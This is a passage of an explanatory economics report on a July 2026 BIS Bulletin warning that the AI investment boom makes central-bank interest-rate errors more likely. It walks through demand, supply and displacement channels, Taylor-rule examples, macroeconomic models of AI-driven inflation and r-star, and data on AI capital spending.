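# Does the AI boom raise or lower inflation? The two forces behind the BIS economists' July 2026 warning on interest-rate errors

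## What the BIS economists said in July 2026

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues warned in *AI and the global economy* (2026) that the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) makes it easier for central banks to set interest rates wrongly. Central banks adjust interest rates mainly to keep inflation, the pace at which prices rise, near a target, which is 2% in the United States and most rich countries. To do that, they have to judge whether spending is outrunning what the economy can produce. Companies are buying chips and building data centres now, which adds to spending and tends to push inflation up. AI may later let each worker produce more, which would add to supply and tend to push inflation down. Nobody knows how large the effect on supply will be or when it will come.

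The six-page paper appeared on 28 July 2026 as No 130 in the Bulletin series of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which was founded in 1930 and is based in Basel. The BIS is owned by 63 central banks, from countries that make up about 95% of world GDP. They use it as a forum for discussion and a source of research, but it does not set any country's interest rates.

Four BIS economists, Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta, Enisse Kharroubi and Matthias Rottner, wrote the Bulletin, which carries a disclaimer that the views are theirs and do not necessarily reflect those of the BIS or its member central banks. Much of the press overlooked this disclaimer. Jones's Reuters article, *BIS says AI boom risks clouding central banks' inflation signals*, credited the institution throughout. Central Banking's *Monetary policy missteps more likely amid AI boom* had "BIS study" in its headline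 and named the authors further down. The BIS did write about AI in its own name in its June annual report, *Progress and peril* (2026). It described AI's eventual effects on productivity and jobs as highly uncertain and asked for monetary policy that would hold up across a wide range of scenarios. The Bulletin is close to that in spirit, but its argument about errors in both directions is the four economists' own and does not commit any central bank to a position.

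### The argument of Bulletin 130

Aldasoro and colleagues begin with the effects on demand, which they can already measure. Firms that build data centres buy equipment, construction work and electricity, and this spending has reached around 1% of GDP in the most exposed economies. Countries that export chips and other AI hardware sell at higher prices, so their incomes grow faster than the volume of their output. Households that own shares in AI companies are spending some of their paper gains. Together these effects make up the demand channel, and its strength varies by country. Countries that import the hardware pay the higher chip prices that raise incomes in Korea or Malaysia, so their terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices) get worse.

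The supply channel, in which AI lowers inflation by letting the economy produce more with the same labour and capital, is far less certain. The economists accept that generative AI has brought sizeable gains on particular tasks, but doubt that anyone can yet estimate the economy-wide gain from those results. Workers and capital would have to move to the firms that use AI well, and firms may spend years reorganising before the gain appears in their output.

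A third force, the displacement channel, complicates the effect on demand. People who lose work to AI, or fear they will, may spend less and accept smaller pay rises. This also pushes inflation down, but by reducing how much the economy buys rather than by increasing how much it can make, as higher productivity does.

The forces also differ in timing. A chip adds to demand in the quarter when somebody buys it, but any productivity gains come later. The BIS economists therefore think AI could raise inflation first and lower it only as productivity gains spread. They already see modest signs of the initial rise and cite Manuel Abecasis of Goldman Sachs, who, according to Fortune (2026), estimated that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to a year's US core PCE inflation, which excludes food and energy.

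That figure comes from Abecasis and covers price pressures that have already appeared. Aldasoro and colleagues do not estimate the size or direction of AI's net effect on inflation. They call the net impact on the economy unclear and expect it to vary between countries and over time. Their warning is therefore about how hard the economy has become to assess, and it does not forecast higher or lower inflation.

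An AI boom is harder to interpret than an ordinary upswing, in which strong growth and heavy investment suggest that demand is running ahead of supply and that the central bank should raise rates. In an AI boom, the same figures may come from a temporary rush of building and share-price gains, a lasting rise in what the economy can produce, or some of each. Jones adds the opposite case, in which productivity gains keep prices down for a while and hide growing demand pressure.

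Two errors become more likely as a result. Central banks will leave rates too low if they overestimate the improvement in supply or underestimate the rise in demand, and will set them too high if they make the opposite misjudgement. The BIS economists call both errors "policy miscalibration"; this report calls them rate errors. Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* says the first leads to higher inflation and the second to an accidental recession.

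The BIS economists propose no particular interest rate for any country. Jones wrote that the BIS stopped short of recommendations, but the economists do offer cautious advice, saying that a "gradual and data-dependent approach" may help reduce the risk of error. They add that AI share prices may rest on expectations that are too optimistic. A sharp fall in those prices would weaken investment and spending, and the demand channel would then reverse, possibly before any large productivity gain had arrived.

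### How a policy rate affects inflation

A central bank controls one interest rate directly or nearly so. This policy rate is usually the rate on overnight loans between banks or on the money that banks keep with the central bank. When it goes up, banks pay more for their own funds and charge more for mortgages and business loans, so some households put off buying a house and some firms put off building a factory. Share and house prices tend to weaken, and the currency tends to strengthen, which makes imports cheaper. With fewer customers, firms find it harder to raise prices, and they compete less for workers, so pay rises more slowly. By most textbook accounts, the full effect on inflation takes a year or more. To avoid acting late, a central bank therefore has to rely on its judgement of where the economy stands rather than wait until it is certain.

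Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. A loan at 4% costs little if prices and incomes are also rising by 4% a year. In October 2026 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) had its policy rate between 3.75% and 4%, and US consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year before, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). That inflation figure is from the PCE index, which the Fed uses for its target. If people expected inflation to stay at that rate, the real policy rate was roughly zero.

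The natural rate of interest, which economists call r-star, is the real rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. A real rate of zero therefore stimulates the economy if r-star is 1% and restrains it if r-star is minus 1%.

Potential output is the most an economy can produce without inflation picking up. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. An economy that produces 101 when its potential is 100 has a gap of plus 1%. Firms in such an economy are short of staff and machines and tend to raise prices. If new technology lifts potential to 101, the gap closes even though actual output has not fallen.

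Economists can measure output, prices and the policy rate, but they have to infer potential output and r-star from models and past trends, and they often revise those estimates years later. AI may be shifting both. It raises potential output if it makes firms more productive. It may also raise r-star, because firms that expect high returns want to borrow more at any given interest rate, and households that expect higher incomes have less reason to save.

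Even the long-run direction of r-star is uncertain. Simulations in the BIS annual report show it rising if AI gives productivity a lasting boost. In another scenario, automation shifts income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners of capital, who spend less of it. R-star then rises at first but later falls below its pre-AI level, because people buy less than the machines can make.

Aldasoro and colleagues name another hidden benchmark, the natural rate of unemployment, at which the labour market pushes inflation neither up nor down. If people who lose their jobs lack the skills for the new ones, unemployment can rise while employers still struggle to hire. A central bank that mistook this rise for a sign of weak demand would be inclined to cut interest rates when it should not.

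### One inflation rate, two kinds of boom

A rule that the Stanford economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 gives a way to put numbers on this. Central banks consult versions of it as a check on their judgement, though none follows it mechanically. With an inflation target of 2%, it runs:

rate = r-star + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The first two terms, r-star and compensation for inflation, add up to a neutral rate. The third adds half a point for every point of inflation above the target. Because the second term already includes inflation in full, the policy rate rises by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. The real rate therefore rises too, which slows spending. The last term adds half a point for each 1% that output is above potential.

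Suppose inflation is 3% and output is 1% above the central bank's existing estimate of potential. In a pure demand boom, the existing estimates still hold, so r-star is 1%, the output gap is +1%, and the rule gives 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.0%. In a true supply boom, AI has raised potential by 1%, so the gap is zero, and has raised r-star to 1.5%. The rule gives 1.5 + 3 + 0.5 + 0 = 5.0%, the same rate.

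A central bank can get the interest rate wrong if it revises only one of the two estimates. If it counts the extra potential output but keeps r-star at 1, it gets a rate of 4.5%. If it raises r-star to 1.5 but still estimates an output gap of plus 1, it gets 5.5%.

| | Output gap +1 | Output gap 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **r-star 1** | 5.0% (right in the demand boom) | 4.5% (too low in both) |
| **r-star 1.5** | 5.5% (too high in both) | 5.0% (right in the supply boom) |

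Each of the half-revised rates is wrong by half a point, or two of the Fed's usual quarter-point steps, whether the boom is in supply or demand. A central bank that mistook a supply boom for a demand boom would get both r-star and the gap wrong but still set the right rate, because the two errors would cancel out.

The two effects cancel only because of the numbers chosen. If the supply boom had raised r-star to 2%, the right rate would have been 5.5%, higher than in the demand boom. If r-star had stayed at 1%, the right rate would have been 4.5%. Higher productivity therefore doesn't necessarily call for lower interest rates. Higher potential output pulls the rate down and a higher r-star pulls it up, so the result depends on which effect is larger. Rainey reports in *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (2026) that the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said in October 2026 that he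 was not worried about an overheating economy, partly because he thinks rising productivity allows faster growth without inflation. That argument is about the output gap and doesn't address whether r-star has risen.

Timing also matters, because r-star can respond to what people expect of AI, whereas potential output rises only once AI is in use and working. Early in a technology boom, an economy may therefore have the higher r-star while it still has the positive gap. In that third situation, 5.5% would be correct. This is one way to arrive at the authors' sequence, in which inflation pressure comes first and relief later.

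### Tariffs and oil

The example assumes 3% inflation and covers only r-star and the gap. In 2026 central banks also had to work out where the inflation came from, because two other shocks that had little to do with AI were raising prices.

One was US tariffs. Yale University's Budget Lab puts the average effective US tariff at 2.5% in January 2025 and 13.8% just before February 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망*. That month, the Supreme Court struck down most of the new duties. President Trump replaced them with a flat 10% levy, which expired on 24 July, and then with duties of 10% or 12.5% on imports from about 60 economies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* (2026). The latter duties began on the Friday before the Bulletin came out, according to ABC News' *What Trump's sweeping new tariffs mean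 for your wallet* (2026). In late November, the administration announced further duties that could begin in January and would raise the average tariff from 11.2% to 13.9%.

A tariff raises the level of prices once. Inflation goes up while shops raise their prices, then drops back if nothing else happens. But this can take a long time. The BIS estimates that the US firms most exposed to the 2025 tariffs absorbed about two thirds of the extra cost in lower profits and passed only a third on to customers, and it suggests that some may have been delaying price rises until trade policy settled. Tariff costs from 2025 may thus reach consumers in the same months as price rises from AI spending. The two effects are also not far apart in size. 정 estimates that the tariffs now in force will raise the level of US consumer prices by 0.6% in the long run, and Abecasis's figure for AI was 0.3 points in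 a single year.

The other shock was to oil supply. War in Iran began on 28 February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, stopped in early March. The BIS puts the loss at more than 10 million barrels of crude a day, or 13% of normal world supply, compared with about 8% in the crises of the 1970s. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose by 67% in less than two weeks to a peak of $120 a barrel. By June, global inflation was half a percentage point higher than before the war, and fertilisers and plastics each cost about 50% more.

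The oil shock had not passed by the end of the year. Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels a day in November, about 80% of the prewar amount, much of it in tankers under US protection, according to the Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026). Brent closed at $95.43 on 2 December, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026).

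The effects of both shocks are hard to separate from those of AI, even in the price of a single good. Asian chipmakers depend on helium from Qatar, which normally leaves through Hormuz, so the war as well as the data-centre boom could cause a chip shortage. Electricity costs more where gas is scarce and where data centres compete for power. Growth figures also combine these effects. Aldasoro and colleagues credit AI spending with supporting growth despite trade tensions and expensive energy, so a moderate growth rate may reflect a strong boom partly offset by two sizeable setbacks.

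Central banks usually "look through" shocks of this kind: they accept a one-time rise in the price level and do not raise rates to fight it, since a higher policy rate cannot produce more oil. The BIS still finds this reasoning compelling, but the central bank has to respond if a shock lasts or if workers and firms begin to build it into pay and prices. Looking through also requires the bank to know how much inflation to disregard, and Taylor's rule shows how much a mistake can change the policy rate. In the demand boom example, r-star is 1 and the gap is plus 1. If the bank decides that one of the three points of inflation comes from temporary tariff and oil costs, it puts 2% into the rule and gets 3.5% instead of 5.0%. If that point actually came from AI spending, the policy rate is 1.5 points too low, three times the error from half-revising r-star and the gap.

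US policymakers were having this argument in late 2026. PCE inflation reached 3.8% in October and core inflation 3.3%, a three-year high. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. Xinhua reported that some at the Fed regarded the tariff and supply shocks as temporary, while others feared that the effects had begun to spread. Financial markets expected the Fed to raise interest rates by a quarter point at its meeting on 8 and 9 December.

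## What economic models predict

Economic theory supports Warsh's argument that higher productivity allows faster growth without inflation, but standard models can produce either higher or lower inflation from the same AI boom. The result depends mainly on whether people expect the productivity gain before it comes, whether it lasts, and whether the extra income goes to people who will spend it.

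### The textbook model

Central bank economists usually start from the New Keynesian model, in which firms change their prices only from time to time. A firm that may be stuck with a price for a year sets it based on the marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) it expects over that year. If a worker earns $30 an hour and makes ten units, each unit costs $3 in wages. If the worker learns to make eleven, the cost falls to about $2.73, but a pay rise to $33 brings it back to $3. Higher productivity therefore lowers inflation only while it grows faster than wages.

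Wages depend on how much people are buying. When spending rises, firms need more hours of work and have to pay more to get them. A small version of the model puts this into two equations, here with quarterly figures and illustrative coefficients:

inflation = 0.99 × inflation expected next quarter + 0.1 × output gap

output gap = output gap expected next quarter − (real interest rate − r-star)

The output gap can replace marginal cost in the first equation because, in this simple economy, wages are high relative to productivity exactly when output is above potential. In the second equation, spending exceeds potential output when the real rate is below r-star, because people then gain little by waiting to buy.

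R-star has a formula of its own. Most people would rather have something now than later, so they need some interest before they will save at all. Economists call this impatience time preference. People who expect higher incomes need more interest still. With logarithmic utility, the common assumption that a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich household as to a poor one, the two motives simply add up:

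r-star = time preference + expected productivity growth

If time preference is 1% a year and people expect productivity to grow by 1.5%, r-star is 2.5%. *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu 2026), a framework written at the New York Fed, uses a more general form that multiplies the expected growth of potential output by a coefficient, which equals one under log utility. In both versions, only future growth affects r-star, so a gain that has already arrived in full raises output but does not change r-star.

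### Gains that fade and gains that last

Suppose productivity unexpectedly rises by 1%, and a tenth of the remaining gain disappears each quarter. Next quarter, productivity will be only 0.9% above its old level. Expected growth is therefore minus 0.1%, and r-star falls by 0.1 percentage points a quarter, or 0.4 points at an annual rate. Households know the gain is temporary, so they save some of the extra income. Their spending rises by less than 1%, so firms can meet it with fewer hours of work, and marginal cost falls.

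The result is different if an increase in productivity growth persists. Suppose quarterly growth rises by 0.25 percentage points and 80% of any increase carries over to the next quarter. People now expect 0.2 points of extra growth next quarter, so r-star rises by 0.2 points a quarter, or 0.8 at an annual rate. Productivity will end up 1.25% higher, but only a fifth of that gain has arrived. Households start spending the rest in advance, so firms need more hours of work than before, and wages rise faster than productivity.

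In the model, the effect of a change in r-star on inflation depends on how the central bank responds. If the bank follows Taylor's rule but keeps its old estimate of r-star, the two equations imply that inflation falls by about 0.5 percentage points when the gain fades and rises by about 0.6 points when faster growth lasts, both at annual rates. If the bank immediately adjusted its estimate by the right amount, inflation would stay on target in both cases. The change in inflation therefore comes entirely from the missed change in r-star, an example of the rate errors that the BIS economists worry about.

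Alberto Musalem, the president of the St. Louis Fed, gave the same account in a May 2026 speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026). He refers to the third chapter of Jordi Galí's standard textbook, where a temporary rise in the level of productivity lowers r-star and a persistent rise in productivity growth increases it. The central bank cuts its policy rate in the first case and raises it in the second. Musalem adds that the demand from a lasting improvement could outweigh the cost savings. He attributes the productivity recovery since the pandemic to automation and more capital per worker, and thinks such a recovery is less likely to last. He considers it an open empirical question whether AI can produce a more lasting one.

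The fading gain is a strange description of the technology itself, because firms that had learned to use AI well seem unlikely to forget how. A permanent gain that arrived overnight would leave r-star unchanged, because there would be no further growth to expect. But new technologies take years to spread, and Lenzu points out that even a one-time gain raises r-star during those years and lets it fall back afterwards. If AI also speeds up research, growth could stay higher for good, and so could r-star. In the simple model, then, an expected gain from AI puts upward pressure on interest rates while much of it is still to come.

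The formula leaves out risk, which can matter a great deal. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, fit a model to AI investment that allows for between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030. Expected long-term growth in the model is about 7% a year, which would raise r-star by several points under the simple formula. But the model's safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points. People who can't tell whether a boom will come want safe assets in case it doesn't, and this demand holds down the safe rate. A central bank that applied the simple formula to the most optimistic growth forecasts could therefore set its policy rate far too high.

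### News of gains that have not arrived

*Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), by Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan of the St. Louis Fed, examines what happens if people become convinced of a productivity boom before it exists. It uses the bank's own model of the US economy, which adds business investment and slow-adjusting wages to the textbook version, where only prices adjust slowly. The simulation begins with a news shock, in which households and firms learn that productivity will be substantially higher in four quarters.

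Potential output has not changed at that point. Households nevertheless start to spend more, as they would if they were confident of a pay rise, and firms invest a little more to prepare for the new technology. Output and inflation rise, and the Fed raises its policy rate. For the first year, an expected increase in supply therefore has the same effects as an ordinary rise in demand.

A small model made up of the two textbook equations and Taylor's rule gives a rough idea of the possible size of the effect. If people learn that productivity will be permanently 1% higher starting in four quarters, inflation immediately rises by 0.8 percentage points at an annual rate. The effect shrinks to 0.3 points by the quarter before the gain. Meanwhile, the output gap widens from about 0.25% to 0.8% as spending climbs towards the income that people expect. These figures apply only to the small model.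 The larger one has more sources of delay, but inflation comes first in both.

If the productivity gain arrives on time, potential output catches up with spending. In the St. Louis simulation, inflation then falls back towards 2% and the Fed can cut rates. Investment keeps growing strongly because the new technology makes capital more profitable. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest this same sequence in the Bulletin.

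If the gain doesn't arrive, the first three quarters are identical, because nobody knows yet that the news was false. In the fourth quarter, people realise that they will not be as rich as they thought, and growth in output and investment drops abruptly. But inflation stays high, since potential output never rose and the price pressure from the year of optimism remains. The simulated Fed keeps its policy rate above normal while growth is weak.

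That outcome depends on the extra detail in the St. Louis model. In the two-equation version, prices depend only on present and future conditions, so inflation would return to target as soon as people learned that the news was wrong. How long inflation outlasts a disappointment therefore depends much more on how slowly wages and prices adjust than on AI. This matters to central banks because the fall in AI share prices that the Bulletin warns of would weaken demand but might not lower inflation quickly.

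Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also ran the simulation with a Fed that keeps its policy rate constant. The initial jumps in output and inflation are substantially larger. When productivity improves, it raises r-star, so the unchanged policy rate stimulates the economy even more than before. Inflation therefore remains above target despite the extra supply. In the small model, if the central bank holds its rate for the four quarters of waiting and only then returns to Taylor's rule, inflation initially jumps by 2 points instead of 0.8.

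All these exercises assume that interest rates don't affect productivity, which St. Louis Fed economists call an important caveat to their own simulation. If the technology already exists and the gains depend on how quickly firms adopt it, high interest rates could slow adoption by making investment more expensive. A central bank that raised rates to fight the inflation from AI optimism might then delay the productivity gain that would have brought inflation down.

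Musalem accepts that financing costs affect research and the adoption of new technology, but doubts that this is a good reason to keep rates low. Policymakers would need to be confident that the technology will raise productivity growth and that the central bank can meaningfully affect investment in it. The public would also have to keep believing in the inflation target. Otherwise, lenders would demand higher long-term interest rates to protect themselves against inflation, and investment would suffer. The St. Louis simulation can't settle the question because neither adoption nor research responds to interest rates in it.

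### What if nobody sees it coming?

Two of the Bulletin's four authors co-wrote an earlier paper on a similar problem, *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024). It uses a model with many industries that buy from one another in the proportions of the US input-output tables. In the model, AI raises total factor productivity growth for ten years, by more in industries that are more exposed to it.

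Their measure of exposure comes from a survey that linked ten uses of AI to 52 abilities people need at work, such as reading or physical strength. They averaged these links for each occupation and then for each industry. Finance and insurance were among the most exposed industries, and farming and transport were among the least.

One run of the model assumes that households and firms foresee the gains, and inflation rises immediately, as in the St. Louis simulation. The other assumes that they don't, and AI lowers inflation at first because production improves before people decide to spend more. Incomes and investment then grow, demand catches up, and inflation rises moderately above its starting level. The policy rate falls and later rises above its initial level. Expectations change the path of inflation but have little effect on where the economy ends up.

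The effects of AI also depend on which industries become more productive. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* includes tests in which AI improves only some industries. For the same total gain in productivity, output grows twice as much when the improvement is in industries that make consumer goods as when it is in industries that make investment goods. The effect on inflation varies even more by industry. An industry's own exposure to AI is a poor guide to how much it will grow, because the industry also benefits from cheaper supplies and richer customers.

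In a later policy brief, *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues judged the case without foresight more likely, based on evidence from earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They therefore leaned towards lower inflation in the short run. In the July 2026 Bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues instead lean towards higher inflation. They write that AI tends to be inflationary in standard models because households spend in anticipation of higher incomes. Households don't need to foresee the boom themselves, they add, because if investors do, share prices rise and shareholders spend more.

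This last point considerably weakens the case for early disinflation. Most families probably haven't planned their budgets around AI, but investors probably have noticed it. Disinflation could still come first if productivity exceeded even investors' expectations, or if people saved more because they feared for their jobs. Aldasoro and colleagues mention both possibilities.

However, neither simulation with foresight quite matches the boom of 2026. In the St. Louis model, firms raise investment only modestly before the gains arrive. In the 2024 BIS model, households consume more at the expense of investment, which takes time to pick up. The actual boom began with companies building data centres. Both models get the direction of demand right but probably overstate consumption's share of it relative to investment.

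### Automation and lost spending

The models described so far don't distinguish between workers and owners of capital, so a dollar of extra income has the same effect whoever receives it. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) separates the two groups. Workers make up 90% of the model's population and spend everything they earn. The other 10% own all the capital, and the richer they are, the more of any extra income they save. Firms produce goods by carrying out many tasks, and AI increases the share of tasks that machines can do. That share equals capital's share of income in this model, so automating more tasks moves income from workers to capital owners, who save much of it.

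In their numerical example, capital's share of income rises from 40% to 43%, and potential output eventually rises by 10%. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged, consumer spending weakens, firms see little reason to invest, and actual output falls by 7%, to 40/43 of its old level. Employment falls too, even though the economy can produce more than before. Workers' income falls by about 12%, because they receive a smaller share of a smaller total, while capital income doesn't change.

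Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity". A single firm that automates cuts its costs and gains customers, but when every firm automates, workers as a group have less to spend, so the firms' sales can fall.

A central bank can keep the economy at full employment instead, and output then booms. But inflation rises at first, which is surprising in a model where automation makes firms more productive. The reason lies in what has to happen to wages. Rearranging the definition of the workers' share of income gives:

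price level = (wage × employment) ÷ (workers' share × output)

If dollar wages and employment stay the same and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 57%, prices must rise by 5.3% unless output also rises. A 5.3% increase in output per worker would keep prices stable, and the full 10% gain would lower them by about 4%. In the simulation, the gain is small at first because firms still have to build the machines. Real wages must fall for firms to keep everyone employed, and because employers rarely cut dollar wages, real wages fall through higher prices. Once enough new capital is in place, inflation dips slightly below target.

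The worst technologies in this respect replace workers without raising productivity much. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call these "so-so technologies". If early AI systems are of this kind, central banks could face rapid automation, a weak job market and high inflation at the same time.

The displacement channel holds down inflation as long as the central bank lets the job losses happen. If it tries to prevent them with low interest rates, inflation may rise instead. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, a central bank that keeps inflation exactly on target has to accept lower employment and a negative output gap during the first phase of automation.

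*Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a 2026 Bank of Canada paper, reaches a related result using a model with two sectors, only one of which uses AI. If AI replaces workers, prices rise in both sectors. If it helps workers produce more, prices fall in the AI sector. As AI spreads, that fall offsets more of the inflation that easy monetary policy causes in the other sector, so a central bank that looked only at the overall inflation rate could believe its policy was harmless. The paper finds a clear short-run problem for the job market in both cases, but the effect on inflation depends on the kind of AI, how widely firms use it and what the central bank does.

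R-star also changes direction in Fornaro and Wolf's full-employment simulation, rising while firms are buying machines and later falling below its starting point. It falls because workers have a smaller share of income and consumer spending is weak for the size of the economy. The early rise depends on firms expecting good sales. If they expect the central bank to let demand weaken, the investment boom never starts. Even with a supportive central bank, r-star falls from the beginning if increasing investment quickly is costly enough.

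A low r-star can leave a central bank without room to cut interest rates. In one version of the example, safe bonds start with a real return of 0.5%, and the central bank can't push the real rate below zero. The r-star that would keep everyone employed eventually falls below zero. Unemployment rises, firms invest less, and potential output suffers. Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments could help by subsidising jobs or cutting taxes on labour, which would lower firms' costs and raise workers' incomes.

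They don't predict such a slump, and they call their choice of numbers "highly speculative". They also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific discovery, which could raise growth enough to make both investors and capital owners spend more. The example shows that higher productivity and weak demand can occur together, but not that a shift of three percentage points in income shares is likely.

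### Four paths for r-star

The BIS annual report extends the same question to 2060, using a model that also divides households into workers and owners of capital. Firms in the model decide whether to develop further automation based on the profits they expect. The model produces four long-run scenarios.

If AI makes little difference, output continues to grow at 2% a year and r-star does not change. If AI gives productivity a limited boost, trend growth rises permanently by a fixed amount, and r-star rises because capital earns more. According to the BIS, a permanent rise like this has not happened since the Industrial Revolution. In the "transformative AI" scenario, AI systems generate new ideas and improve themselves, so growth keeps accelerating. R-star rises here too, although the workers' share of income falls towards zero.

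In the fourth scenario, the "demand bottleneck", r-star first rises and later falls below its pre-AI level. Growth is faster for a while, but firms then expect their market to shrink because people who lose their jobs to automation buy less. The firms stop developing further automation, and growth falls below the old 2% trend.

Workers lose even more of their share of income in the transformative scenario than in the bottleneck, yet there is no shortage of demand, so that loss alone can't cause the bottleneck. The outcome depends on whether firms need consumers for AI investment to be profitable, or whether AI can keep absorbing resources by building more AI. The BIS lists this among the current unknowns, along with how quickly competition will reduce AI companies' profit margins and how soon their products and equipment will become obsolete.

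The BIS expects medium-term inflation pressure to move in the same direction as r-star, upwards if expected productivity raises demand on balance and downwards if the bottleneck dominates. This agrees with the textbook model. A central bank could therefore see both inflation and r-star rise in the early years of either a lasting boom or a bottleneck, since the two scenarios diverge only later.

### When adoption raises costs first

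AI could also push up inflation without any burst of spending by optimistic households. Lenzu divides changes in marginal cost into two parts:

change in marginal cost = cost pressure − effective productivity

Cost pressure includes the strain of producing more, the prices of inputs such as labour and chips, and frictions like expensive credit or difficult hiring. Effective productivity is what firms achieve with their inputs, rather than what the technology would allow if everything worked smoothly. According to Lenzu, inflation falls only if effective productivity rises by more than input costs, so better technology alone isn't enough.

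Firms that introduce AI have to train staff, clean up data, connect new software to old systems and reorganise how people work. For a time they pay for both the old way and the new one. Measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Meanwhile, many firms want the same chips and specialists, which pushes up the price of both. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, makes a similar argument using the J-curve and says that price effects are already visible in input markets.

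The output gap is a poor guide in this situation. In the two-equation model, marginal cost rises only if output is above potential. In Lenzu's version, it can rise while output is at or below potential, because firms are temporarily less efficient. A higher policy rate would limit the inflation but would not shorten the changeover. If share prices are also too high, the central bank may face both inflation and a fragile financial system, which Lenzu describes as an AI-specific form of stagflation.

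Some apparent productivity gains from AI may not lower costs. Many studies measure productivity by a firm's revenue, so AI that improves marketing or helps a firm charge more will register as a productivity gain without making anything cheaper to produce. Lenzu points to early evidence that firms use AI more in marketing and customer support than in production or research. Such gains would raise profits but do little to lower inflation.

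AI may also change how quickly firms pass on costs of any kind. Firms can reprice more often with software that tracks the market and updates prices. In the standard formula, other things being equal, inflation becomes about twice as sensitive to marginal cost if the average price lasts three quarters instead of four. But AI may also lead firms to pay more attention to competitors' prices and less to their own costs, which would make inflation less sensitive to marginal cost. Lenzu concludes that theory can't determine the net effect. A central bank may therefore misjudge AI's effect on inflation even if it estimates both demand and productivity correctly.

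### What has to be true for each result

The models are more alike than their conclusions suggest. They mostly share similar accounts of how firms set prices but make different assumptions about AI. In the table, "up" and "down" are relative to what would happen without AI.

| Assumption | Inflation | R-star |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected gain that fades | Down | Down |
| Faster growth that lasts | Up if policy lags behind r-star | Up |
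| Expected gain that arrives | Up, then back towards target | Up |
| Expected gain that never arrives | Up and slow to fall | Up until people find out |
| Gain over ten years that nobody foresees | Down, then moderately up | Unclear; policy rate falls, then rises |
| Automation with full employment | Up, then slightly below target | Up, then below its old level |
| Demand bottleneck | Up, then down | Up, then below its old level |
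| Adoption costs larger than early gains | Up | Unclear |

Most rows in the table begin with higher inflation. This partly supports the BIS economists' view of the timing, but the models aren't independent confirmation, since most of them assume that people look ahead and spend accordingly. The table also can't show how likely any row is.

The simulations have either everyone or nobody foreseeing the gains, an assumption that is largely untested for AI. In practice, investors may expect a boom while many workers expect to lose their jobs, and so push spending in opposite directions. How long the gains will last is equally uncertain and will take years of data to establish.

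Fornaro and Wolf base their assumptions about how much rich households save on US evidence from before the AI boom, but their figures for automation and potential output are guesses about the future. Nobody has a good measure of adoption costs across the economy, because much of the spending goes on training and reorganisation, which statisticians find hard to count. None of these simulations includes research or adoption decisions that respond directly to interest rates, so the models can't estimate how much a rate rise today would reduce productivity later.

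Fornaro and Wolf also assume a closed economy, with no imports or exports, so their model can't include the terms-of-trade effects that the Bulletin describes.

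## What spending, trade and share-price data show

Company accounts and customs records show much of the demand channel directly, including the foreign trade that Fornaro and Wolf's model leaves out. Trade matters because much of what American companies spend on AI goes to factories in Asia and Mexico.

### How much companies are spending

Aldasoro and colleagues put spending on data centres, including the computers inside them, and on factories for IT equipment at 0.8% of GDP in the United States and over 1% in Australia. They give this measure only for these two countries, which publish unusually detailed investment data. For the euro area and China, they use total IT investment, a much broader category.

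Even the US national accounts do not record AI spending separately. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, describes what researchers can use instead. The Census Bureau counts the construction of data-centre buildings, but most of the value is in the machines inside. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's figure for investment in computers includes ordinary office computers. One way to isolate AI spending is to extend the trend from before 2023 and attribute any spending above it to AI. This method becomes less reliable each year because other changes also move spending away from the old trend.

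Company accounts are more up to date. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to invest more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. Fitzgerald thinks they could spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

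The 2026 total equals about 2.2% of US GDP, nearly three times the Bulletin's figure, mostly because the two measures cover different things. The four companies build worldwide, and Microsoft said only that "more than half" of its 2025 data-centre budget would go to the United States. They also buy things that have little to do with AI. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the property and equipment Amazon owned at the end of 2025. If half of the $720 billion is spent in the United States, that is 1.1% of GDP, or closer to 0.8% without warehouses and delivery vans. However, company totals exclude part of the cost of data centres that tech firms lease from others.

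### Why estimates of AI's share of US growth disagree

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up everything that households, companies, governments and foreign customers buy, then subtracting imports. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a data centre in Texas, including $60 billion on imported chips. US investment rises by $100 billion and imports rise by $60 billion, so US GDP rises by $40 billion, the amount spent on American builders, electricians and equipment. If the exporting countries make the chips entirely themselves, their GDP rises by $60 billion.

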